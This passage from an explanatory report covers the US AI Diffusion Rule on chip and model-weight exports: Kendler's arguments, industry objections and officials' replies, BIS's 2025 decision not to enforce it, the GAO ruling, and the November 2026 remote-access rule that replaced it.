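This difference matters most for model weights. Controlling chips deals with much of the danger if the concern is that China will train military AI. But if the concern is that anyone might misuse a finished model, the weights also need protection, including from thieves with no connection to China. Kendler had spoken at Stanford about the need to stop dangerous software and know-how from spreading, which is compatible with a control on weights. However, her argument for the AI controls themselves was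 about hardware, where American tools gave the United States leverage.

Kendler had also not mentioned Sullivan's aim of keeping the most advanced training in the United States and closely allied countries. She had discussed which buyers deserved trust, rather than where the largest data centers would be located. BIS added on its page for exporters that setting country allocations three years ahead would let companies plan while the bureau limited the risk from "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and largest clusters. Kendler had also promised companies more certainty, but through VEU approvals that did not expire.

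### Her comments after leaving BIS

Kendler criticized proposals for much stricter controls in an interview that Export Compliance Daily published in March 2025. Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next administration, had recommended ending license exceptions for China and grouping it with the countries under the tightest US trade restrictions, such as Cuba and North Korea. Kendler said these steps would be "devastating for U.S. national security" because American technological leadership depended on the trade they would cut off. This is consistent with her earlier view that controls should leave most commerce alone. She did not discuss the AI Diffusion Rule in her published comments, although the same article described it as the administration's most immediate export control task.

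She also called the departure of experienced BIS staff a "tremendous blow" to the bureau. Borman was among those who had left or planned to leave, and William Reinsch, a former senior BIS official, called him "indispensable". These departures mattered for the policy Kendler had promoted because BIS needed experienced staff to vet companies for VEU status and rewrite complicated regulations.

Kendler now advises companies at Mayer Brown, which hired her to help lead its export controls and sanctions practice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mayer Brown Scoops Two Commerce Department Officials as Partners* (2025). Hussain, her former adviser, joined with her. Their clients may have a commercial interest in how the government writes such rules.

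## What did critics object to, how did officials answer, and what became of the rule?

Critics of the AI Diffusion Rule objected to its hurried drafting, its likely harm to American sales, its complexity and its treatment of allies. Raimondo, Sullivan, Estevez and several unnamed officials answered them. Nobody could test either side's predictions, because two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS told its officers not to enforce it. BIS formally removed the rule in November 2026.

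### Rushed rulemaking

John Neuffer, who heads the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the rule "rushed". He said BIS had published it days before a change of administration and without meaningful input from industry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said officials had drafted it in secret. Members of the National Foreign Trade Council, a business association, supported the rule's security aims, but the council objected that BIS had worked outside standard rulemaking procedures. It wanted BIS to publish notices of rulemaking, which let companies comment on a proposal before the agency decides.

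Raimondo replied that her department had "taken pains" to consult industry and lawmakers. Sullivan said agencies had met repeatedly over eight months and had considered what companies told them. Estevez said at CSIS that he talked to the affected companies all the time. If these accounts are accurate, the charge of secrecy is exaggerated, but the procedural complaint stands because officials choose whom to invite to private meetings and companies cannot correct a text they have not seen.

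Some companies had evidently learned what was in a draft of the rule. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud computing provider Oracle, attacked a draft in detail on January 5, 2025, in an essay that a forum user, XYang2023, reposted in *Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*. Glueck wrote that the draft would take effect 60 days after publication and would favor 20 countries. The published rule gave companies about four months and favored 18 countries. BIS had therefore lengthened the timetable, though it is not clear that complaints were the reason.

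Officials also pointed to the 120-day comment period. But comments were due on May 15, the day companies had to start complying with most of the rule, so BIS could not have considered the last comments before those requirements applied unless it postponed them. The period was more useful as a chance to lobby the next administration. "Thank heavens for the 120 days," Nvidia's Tim Teter said in Axios' *What's next for global AI export controls* (2025).

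An unnamed official said that if the administration had waited, buyers, including Chinese ones, would have done "significant stockpiling". The official cited Huawei, which had stored enough chips for years of telecom equipment before strict controls reached it. The risk of stockpiling is a good reason to announce a ban without warning when it applies at once, but a weaker one here, because foreign buyers had four months between the announcement and the compliance date to place orders.

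The same official said American AI models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones and that "every minute counts". Delay does matter more when the lead is short, but the agencies had already spent eight months on the rule. Estevez gave a more practical reason for the date. He said new officials can lose months learning how to issue a regulation, and he did not want to leave them unfinished work. That explains the timing, but it also supports Neuffer's complaint that an outgoing administration was making a major decision for its successor.

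### Losing sales to Chinese suppliers

Neuffer said the rule risked "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". The Computer & Communications Industry Association said it could help the rivals it was meant to constrain. Glueck claimed the draft would shrink the world chip market for American firms by 80 percent and hand it to China. He cited a newspaper article but showed no calculation, and the rule limited sales to most countries rather than ending them.

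Allen asked Estevez at CSIS about a related criticism, that export controls push China to make its own chips. Estevez replied that China had begun doing so with a 2015 industrial plan, well before the chip controls, and that the controls were not speeding it up. His reply did not address the companies' concern that data center developers in India or the Persian Gulf might turn to Huawei if they could not get enough Nvidia chips.

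Allen had better evidence on that point. He said SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips) a month, and that only about 20 percent of the chips worked. He concluded that the alternative to American AI chips was "no AI chips". If his figures were right, Huawei had few chips to offer foreign customers in early 2025. However, Allen got the production figure secondhand, from someone in touch with Huawei's suppliers, and the rule set limits through 2027, by which time Chinese output could have grown. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, expected any competitive harm to appear over the medium and long term, according to Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025).

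The official estimate of a six-to-18-month lead compares AI models, and a country can lead in models and still lose chip customers. Sullivan's economic argument was that the rule would stop the infrastructure for training advanced AI from moving offshore, as chip and battery manufacturing had. That might benefit American data centers, but it offers little to a chip maker with customers abroad.

### Complexity and reach

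Glueck agreed that the government should control the use of AI chips for designing weapons of mass destruction or developing the most advanced models, but he complained that BIS would regulate nearly all commercial cloud computing to do so. He wrote that AI chips had become ordinary parts of cloud services and that banks used them to reduce fraud. He objected that the security standard for UVEU status was meant for sensitive government data, which most commercial data centers did not hold. He also asked whether replacing old chips would count toward a country's limit, and how the rule would treat a national healthcare system or a bank that kept cloud equipment in its own buildings.

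Officials answered mainly by pointing to the low-volume exception. A White House fact sheet said that orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no license and that these made up the "overwhelming majority" of orders. Estevez gave the example of a bank building a server farm for its own calculations. The exception meets the objection for that bank but does much less for a cloud company, which may need tens of thousands of chips. The fact sheet also counted orders rather than chips, so a few large orders could still have made up most of the trade.

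Glueck had called the exception "almost meaningless", partly because he understood that the draft put a country-wide cap on it. In the published rule, low-volume orders did not count toward a country's allocation, so that part of his criticism no longer applied.

Nvidia complained that BIS was controlling technology already found in gaming computers. BIS had exempted most such products, but Teter said the exemptions created a "legal morass" because BIS had not defined the terms that separated data center chips from others.

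As an alternative, Glueck proposed that the government look for the very large data centers that could train the most advanced models. He argued that nobody could hide them because they use so much electricity, so officials could identify their owners and customers and regulate only those. His plan would have spared most cloud companies a lot of paperwork. But it would not have caught a dealer who smuggled chips to China in small batches, or a Chinese company that rented from several medium-sized data centers. Glueck thought large-scale diversion from American cloud providers would be noticed, and he may have been right, but many of the chips in question belonged to foreign companies with less to lose.

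Officials disagreed about whether BIS could administer such a complicated rule. One told reporters that BIS had enough resources to enforce it, though it could use more. The next day Estevez said he needed more agents, more licensing officers and a new computer system, since the existing one could not search for past licenses to a blacklisted company.

### Allies outside the exempt group

BIS left Poland and Estonia, both NATO members, off the list of allied destinations. Semafor reported an outcry in some European capitals and quoted one European official's full text message, "W.T.F."

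Of the four main objections, officials answered this one least. Estevez said buyers almost anywhere could get large numbers of chips through licenses, VEU status, American cloud companies or agreements between governments. A Polish company could therefore still have bought chips, but Estevez did not explain why Poland should need these routes when Spain did not. BIS had published general criteria for the list, but unless it explained how Poland fell short of them, the Polish government could not know what to change.

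### Support for the rule

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, had written to the Commerce Department before the rule's launch, encouraging it to proceed. An unnamed official cited Republican support as evidence that the controls were bipartisan. The opposition was also bipartisan, with Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, having warned the administration against "draconian restrictions".

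Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research institute, supported strict controls. He told Semafor that the United States should share its technology only with trusted allies and partners, and could not let the Chinese Communist Party smuggle or steal it, even if industry disliked the controls. Axios argued that licensing would also show the government where chips were going, which would make it harder for China to get them through other countries. Like Kendler's earlier arguments, these arguments do not explain why BIS should cap a friendly country's purchases.

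Gertz thought the Trump administration was unlikely to repeal the rule completely. Republicans who wanted tight controls on China had supported it, and the new president had many such people around him.

### The decision not to enforce it

In April 2025 a group of Republican senators urged the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to withdraw the rule. On May 13 BIS announced that it would publish a formal rescission, tell its enforcement officers to ignore the rule in the meantime, and issue a replacement "in the future", according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

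BIS repeated objections that critics had been making since January. It said the requirements would have burdened companies, stifled American innovation, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", in a passage quoted by Kharon, which sells data on sanctions and trade risks. The announcement came with three guidance documents aimed more narrowly at China. In one, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export controls and lead to prison or heavy fines. The government would now try to keep customers from switching to Chinese suppliers by threatening buyers of Chinese chips as well as by offering more American ones.

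BIS did not publish the formal rescission for another 18 months, and the rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO decided on May 12, 2026 that the promised rescission was not yet a final action, so there was nothing to review. But it found that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, because it suspended licensing and reporting requirements for everyone. The act requires an agency to send a new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and BIS had not sent this one.

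Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in force and that companies had no valid exemption from it. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so a company that relied on the announcement in 2025 was trusting later officials to honor it.

The unrepealed text also caused confusion about an older control. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies to a different section of the regulations, and exporters asked whether it had lapsed along with the rest of the rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance that the requirement remained fully in force, according to another law firm, Greenberg Traurig. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had already loosened the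 policy on direct sales that January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to send certain chips to China and Macau.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS wrote that the rule "has never been enforced". This is a narrower claim than saying it was never law, and it is consistent with the GAO's decision.

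The repeal removed the worldwide license requirement and the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it kept the old rule's exception for companies that develop, manufacture or store chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS also restored the license requirements for the groups of countries it had covered before 2025, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Poland and Estonia are not among the countries covered.

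| Subject | AI Diffusion Rule | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where chip exports need a license | Every country, with exceptions | Countries covered before 2025, plus five more |
| Limit on a country's total | Fixed allocation for most countries | No allocation |
| American companies' data centers abroad | UVEUs could place at most half their computing power outside the United States | Exempt from the license requirement for the five added countries if the seller reports to BIS |
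| Renting chips to Chinese companies | Limits on renting for training the most advanced models | License needed above 12 million TPP |
| Model weights | License for the most advanced closed models | No specific control |

The main new control covers rentals, a gap that remained while BIS left the old rule unenforced. A seller needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. At 15,800 TPP per chip, that is about 760 chips, less than half of what one buyer could have received each year under the old low-volume exception. Linked data centers count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among them. If a data center takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, its operator needs a license too. Data centers that already had such customers got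 90 days to obtain one.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. It will review applications for everything else case by case, so the rule does not ban rentals outright. The control also depends on what sellers and operators know about their customers, so BIS requires them to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership, which a determined customer will try to hide.

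The exemption for American companies in the five added countries is close to what Glueck wanted, since he had argued that American cloud providers were not the source of the danger. A French company building a data center in Malaysia, however, needs a license. Under the old rule, both American and French companies could have applied for UVEU status, so allied companies are now at a disadvantage there. BIS had previously offered governments larger allocations for protecting chips, but it now warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter chip controls.

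BIS again skipped the procedure that critics had wanted in 2025. As Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported, it issued another interim final rule without prior notice and comment. This one took effect three days after BIS made the text public, with 60 days for comments afterwards. Its authors were not at BIS, either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for artificial intelligence.)

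BIS presented the rule as a way to close the remote access gap. Many lawmakers also wanted to close it, and the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Moolenaar, who had supported the AI Diffusion Rule, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such loopholes for years.

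A scandal at Nvidia probably affected the timing of the announcement. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as the company's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026), Huang returned to the job after 11 days and faced questions in Congress about export controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reported that the rule was the first policy response to the affair. But officials probably did not write its 132 pages in a few days, and Morrison Foerster noted that lawyers had generally expected some of the changes.
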